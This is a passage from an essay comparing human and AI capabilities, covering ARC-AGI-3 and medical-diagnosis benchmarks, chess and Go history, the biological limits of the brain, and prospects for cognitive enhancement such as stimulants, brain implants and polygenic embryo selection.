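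A player scores well by needing few moves. To set the human standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves on each level among those who finished it. The standard therefore reflects a typical successful player. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game can be solved by someone, not that a typical person can solve them all.

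In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard setup, 81.2%.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted one it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which the software condenses when it gets too long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the higher score to this surrounding software. OpenAI had already made the opposite case in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that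 agents do best when they remember what they have done. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing a game does not forget her train of thought after every move. The standard setup is still useful for comparing different companies' models.

On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people even when it won. In these games, people no longer lead at learning a new task from little experience, which was supposed to be a human strength.

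People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed, so the same money would have paid for about a thousand human attempts, many times the number of games in the test. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most of life. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as matching human intelligence in general, and plans another test for early 2027 that will require players to come up with new ideas.

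### Diagnosis

In medicine, researchers can compare machines directly with trained professionals. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, as Microsoft AI (2026) reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the AI was right 83% of the time. The physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. (These figures differ from the better-known ones that Microsoft gave for MAI-DxO in June 2025, 85.5% against about 20%. The physicians in that earlier study had to work without textbooks or colleagues.)

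The journal's cases put the doctors at a disadvantage, even with reference materials. Medical journals tend to publish unusual cases, and a generalist who met one in practice would probably call a specialist. On the more typical cases, the gap shrinks from 47 points to 33, which is still very large.

A simulated patient is also easier to question than a real one, who may forget symptoms or hide them. A written case has already turned the examination into words, and may leave out something a doctor would notice in the room. Much of everyday medicine also consists of deciding that nothing serious is wrong, and a test of puzzles with known answers measures little of that skill. The study is good evidence that the AI reasons better than generalists from a description of a patient. Researchers would need a trial with real patients to find out whether they would do better under the AI's care.

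### Where people still lead

People still do better work on most freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes its index as a test of economically valuable remote work. The index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers, and human judges compare the AI's work on each one with a paid professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

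The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that later models reached 4.17%, 8.3%, and then 15.8% with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

The professionals did better on the other 58.7% of projects, but an AI would not need 100% to equal them. Suppose that an AI were exactly as good as the professionals, so that it won as often as it lost. Ties count in its favour, so if t is the share of ties, its score would be

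(1 + t) / 2.

If 30% of projects were ties, for example, parity would be 65%. Parity is never below 50%, so at 41.3% the machine is still behind, however many ties there are. But it is not far behind, and the top score rose by more than 25 points between July and November.

Even a score at parity would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants and gathered the necessary files, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

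Every test so far takes place on a computer, so none covers physical work. People still do nearly all the world's plumbing, nursing and building. That is weaker evidence of a human lead than a direct contest would be, because a robot can be capable of a job and still too expensive to use. But a model's score in mathematics is almost no evidence of whether it could control a robot well enough to rewire an old house.

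People also learn far more from each word they read or hear. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about three billion words in seventy years. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which is several thousand lifetimes of reading. This comparison overstates people's advantage a little, because evolution had already shaped the brain before the reading began. The ARC-AGI-3 results also show that a model trained on this much text can then learn a new game from very few moves.

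### Has anyone won back a lost lead?

In chess, people lost the lead slowly and never regained it. The world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. For some years afterwards it was unclear who was stronger. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches with other programs in 2003. In 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in what is probably the last human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz the following year, and the gap has since grown so wide that such matches have lost their point. (Teams of people and chess programs stayed competitive for longer, but that is the assisted comparison.)

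People can never regain the lead in checkers. In 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and their program Chinook cannot lose.

In Go, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, three to nil in 2017. Professionals improved by studying such programs but remained well behind them. Then Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to find weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games by exploiting a flaw in how KataGo judges certain large groups of stones that form a closed loop. KataGo rates these groups as safe until it is too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned to exploit this flaw and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo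 without a computer's help during play.

The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but the attacker is otherwise bad at Go, and ordinary amateurs can beat it. No single number for playing strength can describe all three results, which is a reason to be wary of treating intelligence as one number too.

Pelrine's wins are a narrow exception to machine superiority. People needed a machine to find the weakness, and a professional who plays KataGo in the normal way still loses. But programmers have found the weakness surprisingly hard to repair. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried training on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations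 on the same trick.

Outside games, people have mostly regained the lead by changing the test. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines master something, people stop counting it as real intelligence, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. People stopped treating chess as a measure of thought soon after Deep Blue won. The ARC Prize Foundation changes the test openly, designing each new one to find whatever people can still do better. Its first test, from 2019, was not beaten until 2024. Astra scored 95% on the second about eighteen months after the test's release in March 2025, and reached the human standard on the third in six months. Each new test put people ahead again for a while, but they had not become more able, and the later leads were much shorter than the first.

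### Do high scores show thinking?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers lack good methods for measuring what machines can do. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and suggests studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. As a caution, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unconscious movements by the people asking the questions, and failed when they did not know the answer.

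If a person passes a hard exam, we assume that she can do many related things, because those abilities usually go together in people. A machine may pass the same exam by a different method and lack the related abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation found a possible case of this while testing Google's Gemini 3 on one of its earlier tests. In its reasoning, the model used the correct code for turning numbers into colours, though nobody had given it the code, which suggests that its training had included many similar puzzles. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

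The usual reply is that for many purposes the result matters more than the method. A client who pays for a logo wants a good one, and a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis is valid however anyone found it. Open problems also guard against the horse's trick, because nobody knows the answers yet. Solving two of the 68 is therefore better evidence of real mathematical ability than a near-perfect score on questions whose answers are already known.

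Mitchell's objection is stronger where nobody can check the result in time. A doctor who relies on an AI's diagnosis needs to know which patients it is likely to misdiagnose, and she can't learn that from an average score. Similarly, nobody could have learned about the loops from KataGo's excellent record against professionals.

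## What limits the human brain, and do the same limits bind machines?

Once machines have taken the lead at a task, people have rarely won it back by getting better. One explanation is that the brain's size, energy supply, signal speed and development impose biological limits, while engineers can keep making machines larger and faster. Measurements favour machines on most counts, but better parts do not necessarily improve how well a machine thinks.

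### Slow signals

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate by sending brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along fibres called axons. Neurons in the mammalian cortex, the outer layer of the brain, send only a few spikes a second on average, according to Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. The neurons that carry signals out of the eye can average 50 spikes a second under strong stimulation, but Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, cites an estimate that axons across the cortex can sustain an average of about seven at most. The transistors on a modern chip can switch more than a billion times a second.

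Spikes also travel slowly. Take a signal that has to cross 10 centimetres of brain. At 10 metres a second, an ordinary speed for an axon, it takes

0.1 / 10 = 0.01 seconds.

Light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second, so it covers the same distance in

0.1 / 200,000,000 = 0.0000000005 seconds.

The fibre is 20 million times faster. Hofman reports that the fastest axons carry a signal across the whole cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, but the fibre is still millions of times faster than even those.

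Engineers can use this speed to make a machine larger as well as quicker. Light in a fibre covers 2,000 kilometres in a hundredth of a second, so computers in different countries can exchange signals as quickly as neurons 10 centimetres apart. Delay still limits machines. *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer* (Végh and Berki, 2022) points out that information can't travel faster than whatever carries it, in a computer or in a brain. A chip can sit idle for a hundred steps or more while one number arrives from memory.

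The brain can do some things quickly even though its neurons are slow, because billions of them work at the same time. A person can recognise an object in about half a second, which leaves time for perhaps a hundred neurons to fire one after another.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also estimated how fast people think and act deliberately. They measured this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Their main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

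2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

A keyboard has dozens of keys, but a character of English text carries only about one bit of information because English is so predictable. After "th", the next letter is very often "e". Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

The fingers don't seem to be the bottleneck. A champion "speedcuber" studied a scrambled Rubik's Cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 a second. Zheng and Meister found broadly similar rates for many other activities:

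| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a scrambled cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Ten bits a second is a rough figure, and some of the rates are four or five times higher. The rate also depends on what one counts. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) found that people reacted 32 milliseconds later for each extra bit of information in a sequence, which implies a rate of about 31 bits a second. Even a factor of five is small compared with what the senses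 take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second.

Critics object mainly to what the figure leaves out. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a reply by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand and walk would give a "vastly higher bit rate", although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that all the estimates come from people using their ordinary bodies to do fixed tasks.

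A bigger problem for comparing people with machines is that bits per second measure how fast someone makes choices, not how good the choices are. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so choosing one takes about five bits. A grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes before moving therefore produces less than a hundredth of a bit per second, about a thousandth of the typist's rate.

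A language model that writes 400 characters a second produces 400 bits a second, at the rate of one bit per character used for typists. This speed is an advantage when there is a lot to write or little time to react. Zheng and Meister note that programs may compete against people in tournaments of StarCraft, a fast strategy game, only if they act no faster than people can.

People also pursue only one line of thought at a time. Even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, and a guest at a party can follow only one conversation. One explanation Zheng and Meister discuss is that brains evolved to steer animals, and an animal can be in only one place at a time. A machine can try many approaches to a problem at once, if its owner will pay for them. ProofCouncil, which runs Astra repeatedly, beat Astra on its own in the First Proof test, but cost about fifty times as much.

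### Memory

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind at once. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, plus or minus two. With practice, people can fit more into each item. Chess masters remember a board as a few familiar groups of pieces, whereas a beginner remembers each piece separately. Google's Gemini 1.5, a language model from 2024, could take in a million tokens at once, about the length of several long novels. Language models can overlook a detail in the middle of such a long text, but a person can't memorize even one page word for word without effort.

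Long-term storage probably doesn't limit people, because they run out of time to learn long before they fill it. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each can store perhaps five bits in its strength. Zheng and Meister put the total at roughly 50 terabytes. A person who learned 10 bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

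### Energy, skulls and birth

Hofman puts the brain's power consumption at 15 watts, and *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026) uses the textbook figure of 20. That is little for a machine but a lot for an animal. According to *From fossils to mind*, the adult brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy. In young children, when neurons are forming the most connections, it uses more than 60% of the body's resting energy.

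Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation. This helps explain why neurons fire so rarely. *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* argues that evolution has usually made neurons in the brain maximise the information they send per unit of energy, even when this makes them slower.

The skull is another obvious constraint, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and a wider pelvis would make walking less efficient. Yet the average human brain has grown from about 600 cubic centimetres in *Homo habilis* to 1,350 today. Hofman doubts that birth sets the limit, since much of a child's brain growth happens later. He also thinks blood could supply and cool a much larger brain, and cites a calculation that heat and energy alone would not prevent it from growing to at least ten times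 its present size. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* emphasises energy more, and reports good evidence that brain size in apes and humans depends on how much energy a mother can give her child early in its development.

### Why a bigger brain is not simply a better one

An elephant's brain weighs 4 to 5 kilograms, about three times as much as a human one, according to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*. *Brain death criterion and organ donation* says that how much information a brain can process depends on how many neurons the cortex has, how densely they are packed, how far apart they are, and how fast their axons conduct. Making a brain bigger can add neurons but also put them farther apart, which works against the gain.

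Hofman explains the difficulty as a problem of wiring. If each of U units sends a connection to every other unit, the number of connections is

C = U(U − 1).

If every unit sends a connection to every other, ten units need 90 connections and twenty need 380, so doubling the units more than quadruples the wiring. Real brains need far fewer because they connect mainly neighbours, but long-distance wiring, known as white matter, still takes up a larger share of larger brains. It makes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35% in humans. Hofman's model predicts about half in a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres. Signals also take longer to travel along longer axons. Thicker axons conduct faster, but they take up more room, which increases the distances between neurons.

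Hofman calculates that a brain built like ours would reach its greatest processing power at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, and that modern humans have about two-thirds of that power. Reaching the maximum would be a gain of 50%. He also cites a model by Cochrane and colleagues in which we are 20 to 30% below the optimum, which occurs at about twice the present brain volume. Closing that gap would be a gain of 25 to 43%. Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence.

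That conclusion depends on a rough stand-in for intelligence. The peak at 3,500 cubic centimetres is the size at which the parts of the brain outside the cortex would be largest. Beyond that point the cortex would grow at their expense, and Hofman expects the brain to become worse at combining information. This is plausible, but we cannot infer from it how much better anyone would be at physics with a larger brain. Hofman acknowledges that the model also assumes the brain's basic design stays the same.

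### Trade-offs

Evolution is also limited by trade-offs between mental abilities. Concentration helps people finish tasks, but too much of it can make them persist with a method that isn't working. An exceptional memory can also cause problems. The psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits. Shereshevskii had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression and could not pick out the features that stayed the same.

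Natural selection should push competing abilities towards a balance at which any further gain in one would cause a larger loss in the other. Suppose two abilities share a fixed supply of energy, and each scores the square root of its share. An equal split gives each a score of about 0.71. Giving the first ability 70% of the energy raises its score by 0.13 to 0.84, but lowers the second's by 0.16 to 0.55.

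In the example, an equal split is the best use of a fixed supply, but if the supply grew by half, both scores would rise to 0.87. The example therefore doesn't show that humans are already about as clever as they can be. The balance our ancestors reached also suited their circumstances, in which food was often short, and evolution favours people who raise surviving children, whether or not they are good at mathematics.

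Differences among living people are another reason to doubt that we are at the limit. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do better on others too, whereas if trade-offs dominated, they would tend to do worse. And the best mathematicians have brains of roughly ordinary size and power consumption, so the average person must be well short of what a human brain can do. Nobody knows how far the best people are from that limit.

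I think the evidence for a biological ceiling close to the best human performance is weak, but there is much stronger evidence that unaided people will improve slowly. Even if Hofman's model is right and people could somehow gain 50%, a company can buy 50% more computing power.

### Copies

Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, and nobody can copy the result. A trained AI model is a set of files, which its owner can copy exactly and run on as many chips as are available. If a model learns to read X-rays, a thousand copies can soon do the same, whereas a thousand radiologists each have to go through medical school. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, expects easy copying to be one of the immediate differences between a society of software minds and our own.

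Machines can also share what they learn more directly than people can. Xie and Alanwar point out that no two brains share a memory. To pass on an idea, a person has to speak, write or move, and someone else has to hear or see it. A developer can train one copy of a model and then replace all the others with it.

In practice, most language models do not change permanently as they work, so what one copy discovers is lost unless someone saves it as notes or uses it in further training. Végh and Berki even argue that computers cannot keep learning as brains do throughout life. Retraining partly solves the problem, but combining what two copies learned separately is difficult because both may have changed the same internal numbers in conflicting ways.

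Identical copies of a program also make the same mistakes. Anyone who has learned to exploit a weakness in the Go program KataGo can use it against every copy. A thousand people with different educations are more likely than a thousand copies to include one who notices the problem.

### The brain's economy

How much computing the brain does is uncertain. Hutter cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, which researchers reached by counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of small pieces of brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that handles hearing. Counting synapses gives 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 operations a second if the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each synapse receives five spikes a second, and each spike counts as one operation.

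*Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites an older estimate by Ralph Merkle of 10^12 to 10^15. Hutter's highest figure is 10,000 times Merkle's lowest. The uncertainty is so large because nobody knows how much of a neuron's activity matters for thinking. If the detailed chemistry of each synapse matters, even Hutter's figure is too low.

Whether the brain is more efficient than a computer chip depends on which estimate of the brain's speed is right. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second and draws up to 700 watts. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, it is 35 times as efficient as the H100. If it performs 10^16, it is 350 times as efficient. At Merkle's lowest estimate, the H100 would be nearly 30 times as efficient as the brain. Newer chips are more efficient than the H100.

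The laws of physics leave plenty of room for both brains and machines to improve. *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* calculates that 20 watts at body temperature could in principle rewrite 6.7 × 10^21 bits a second. That is hundreds of thousands of times Hutter's upper estimate, although one operation usually involves more than one bit.

The brain also learns from far fewer words than a language model does, but words are not its only data. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation by the computer scientist Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through her eyes, or fifty times the text in the largest training sets. If what she sees helps her understand what she hears, she learns language from much more data than the words alone. Still, most of this visual data is repetitive, and a child who has heard a new word once or twice can often use it correctly.

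### What limits machines

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine (a simple theoretical model of a computer) cannot. These limits give humans no advantage over machines, because brains are physical too.

Power, heat and the supply of chips matter more in practice. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, uses as much power as 50 million brains. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Hutter notes that even if intelligent software designed better computers, factories would still have to make them.

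These constraints can slow machines down for years, but unlike the size of a skull, they can be eased. Companies can build more power stations and factories, and each new generation of chips can do more with the same electricity. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology eventually stops improving, but expects another to replace it each time. That has happened several times in computing, most famously when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but a replacement may not always arrive on time.

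### Why speed is not enough

Zheng and Meister write that machines will excel at any task people now perform, simply because computing power doubles every two years. Recent results fit the prediction fairly well, but growth in computing power is too simple an explanation. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 operations a second in 2011, matching Hutter's highest estimate for the brain, yet nobody knew how to make it hold a sensible conversation. That still required better methods and a great deal of training.

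Greater speed also helps little when each step in a problem opens many possibilities. A typical chess position has 35 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility has to do 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead, counting each player's turn as a move. A computer 20 million times faster could look fewer than five moves further ahead, because five more moves would take more than 50 million times as much work.

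Hutter treats faster computation and greater intelligence as separate things for this kind of reason, though it remains a question whether speed alone could make a mind superior to ours. In chess, at least, how a program uses its speed can matter more than how many positions it examines. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero played a hundred games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 but put far more calculation into judging each one, and it won 28 games and drew the other 72.

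## Could people be enhanced fast enough to keep pace?

Schooling and better food have already produced most of the mental gains they can in rich countries, and natural selection is far too slow to help. That leaves cognitive enhancement, which means deliberately raising a person's unaided mental ability by genetic, medical or electronic means. Some methods work within an hour but have very little effect, and others would take decades.

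### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Students and shift workers already take stimulants to think better. Roberts and colleagues pooled experiments on healthy adults in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020). Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tests by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the wakefulness drug modafinil by 0.12. Dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. On the IQ scale, those gains would equal about three and two points, and they last only until the drug wears off.

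Stimulants seem to make people work harder rather than think better. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 volunteers puzzles that involved packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. After taking stimulants, people put in more effort but made worse choices, and they solved no more puzzles. In a 2017 trial by Franke and colleagues, chess players who took modafinil or methylphenidate spent longer on their moves and lost more games by running out of time, though they did somewhat better in the remaining games.

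Electrical stimulation has a similar record. In 2015 Horvath and colleagues reviewed experiments in which healthy people received a single session of weak current through the scalp, and found no reliable effect on thinking. The more impressive results come from people whose memory has declined. In 2019 Reinhart and Nguyen used a rhythmic current to raise the working memory of people in their sixties and seventies to about the level of people in their twenties. The effect lasted at least 50 minutes. Restoring lost memory is valuable, but it doesn't show that stimulation can raise a healthy young mathematician above her normal level.

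### Brain-computer interfaces

In most experimental brain-computer interfaces, a surgeon places fine electrodes in or near the parts of the cortex that control movement, and software learns which patterns of electrical activity go with which intended movements. The user then moves a cursor or speaks through a synthetic voice by trying to move.

Neuralink, a company that Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, reported in 2024 that its first user had controlled a cursor at 8 bits a second. Its own engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Implants that decode attempted speech are slower by this measure. Willett and colleagues (2023) reached 62 words a minute with a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly, although the software got about a quarter of the words wrong. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is

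62 × 5 / 60 ≈ 5 bits per second,

or half the rate of an expert typist. A system that Card and colleagues described in 2024 got more than 97% of words right, but at only about 32 words a minute.

Few people have such implants. By the end of 2023, all the research groups in the field had implanted fewer than a hundred people, and Neuralink counted 21 participants in January 2026, two years after its first operation. Most users are paralysed or have lost their speech. For them five bits a second is a large improvement, but a healthy person can already type faster than that. The surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and in Neuralink's first user most of the electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks.

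Implants will probably transmit faster as engineers add electrodes, but it is unclear how much a healthy person would gain. If Zheng and Meister are right that deliberate thought runs at about ten bits a second, people can already type about as fast as they think. A novelist who writes 1,000 words a day could type them in under nine minutes at 120 words a minute. An implant that wrote instantly would save her only those minutes, because she spends the rest of her working day deciding what to write.

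Getting information into the brain is also hard to improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, discuss the problem in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that screens already deliver the internet to the brain, and that the visual cortex is very good at taking in words. To beat reading, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with what a person already thinks, believes and can do. Scientists don't know how the brain stores any of this. Two French speakers presumably store the language in different patterns of connections, so engineers couldn't simply copy the patterns from one brain to the other.

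An implant that enlarged working memory, or let someone follow two lines of thought at once, would improve thinking itself, but nobody has built one. The closest thing is a device that Hampson and colleagues tested in 2018 on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. It stimulated the region with patterns based on each patient's brain activity when they remembered successfully, and improved their recall by about 35%.

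### How much can parents gain by choosing an embryo?

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and companies now offer to predict which would grow into the most intelligent child. They read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up many small genetic differences that each change the prediction slightly. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reports that Orchid Health calculates only health risks, while Herasight and Nucleus Genomics also predict IQ.

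The expected gain depends on two things, how many embryos the parents have and how widely the embryos' scores differ:

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(r² / 2)

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ten draws it is 1.54. The share of the variation in IQ that the score explains in the general population is r². The formula halves it because only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs among the children of the same parents. The other half consists of differences between families, and parents can't choose a different family. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation, the gain is

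1.54 × 15 × √0.05 ≈ 5 IQ points.

Each additional embryo helps less than the one before. E(n) is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.87 for twenty and 3.24 for a thousand, so a couple using the same score could expect to gain only about 11 points from a thousand embryos.

Published estimates of the gain range from about 2.5 IQ points to more than 11, mostly because of different assumptions about how accurate the score is. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gave an optimistic estimate of about 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. It assumed that the embryos' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which by the formula requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Branwen, 2016) put the upper bound at 9 points, using an estimate that common genetic variants explain at least a third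 of the variation.

Real polygenic scores are much weaker. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the scores then available would gain about 2.5 IQ points. They also studied 28 large families whose children had grown up, and the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven of them. Height is easier to predict from genes than intelligence is. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev calculates that even the best possible score of this type would explain about 14% of the variation in IQ, and that using it to choose among ten embryos would gain about 6 points. The scores available to him explained 4.9%.

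### The 14-point claim

In September 2026 the founder of Nucleus Genomics announced that its newest models could "optimise" an embryo's DNA by up to 14 IQ points. The company charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF, according to Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*.

The 14 points are the gap between the highest and lowest scores among ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's technical document from the same month puts the expected gap at 14.3 points. Parents who skip the test get an embryo chosen without regard to IQ, which on average has an average score. Compared with that, the company puts the gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo at 7.2 points.

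Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variation. Putting 19% into the formula gives 7.1 points, so the company's arithmetic is sound and the disagreement is about the score:

| Score | Share of IQ variation explained | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Available score cited by Gusev | 4.9% | 3.6 points |
| Best possible score, according to Gusev | 14% | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus's 2026 score, according to Radar Digital | 19% | 7.1 points |
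| Upper bound from Branwen | 33% | 9.4 points |
| Score that Shulman and Bostrom would need | 50% | 11.5 points |

If well-off families share certain genetic variants and also send their children to better schools, a score can look better than it is because it may partly reflect schooling. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers need to check whether the score predicts differences between siblings. Nucleus did this with about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Its 19% is still above Gusev's ceiling, which he published before Nucleus made its claim. Part of the gap could come from the intelligence tests used, since short, unreliable tests miss some of the genetic variation. Branwen's upper bound, for example, rises from 33% to 44% with better testing.

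InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reports another objection, from the computational biologist Lior Pachter. He argues that a 10.8-point gain claimed by Nucleus assumes that people do not choose partners of similar ability, which is false for cognitive traits. (Nucleus's expected gap between the best and worst of five embryos is also 10.8 points.) When partners are similar, more of the genetic variation lies between families and less among siblings. If the two parents' genetic scores correlate at 0.2, siblings have 40% of the variation instead of half, and a gain of 7.2 points shrinks to 6.4.

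All these figures come from statistical models, because no one has yet followed a group of selected children to adulthood. They assume the best embryo becomes a child. If it fails to implant and the parents use the second best of ten, the 5-point gain in the first example falls to 3.4. Many couples have far fewer than ten embryos.

A gain of 5 points would also be hard to notice in any one child. Gusev notes that when a person takes an IQ test twice, a month apart, the two scores differ by 8 points on average. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the selected child would score below an unselected brother or sister more than a third of the time.

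The effect on a population could be smaller still. About 2% of American babies are born through IVF. If all their parents selected for IQ and gained 5 points, the national average would rise by 0.1 points, about as much as the Flynn effect used to add every four months. Selection would have a larger effect at the top of the range. A 5-point gain would nearly triple the share of selected children with an IQ above 145, but because so few children would be selected, the number of such people in the whole population would grow by less than 4%.

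### The twenty-year wait

Parents who choose an embryo today will have a baby in 2027. She could start university in about 2045 and, if she becomes a scientist, will probably finish her doctorate in her late twenties. A gain of 5 to 7 IQ points after twenty years is at most about a third of a point a year, roughly the pace of the Flynn effect.

AI is improving much faster than enhancement could improve people. Leading models reached the human standard on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the test's release. Nobody can convert such scores into IQ points, but even if the gain from enhancement were several times larger than expected, it would arrive after many more generations of AI models.

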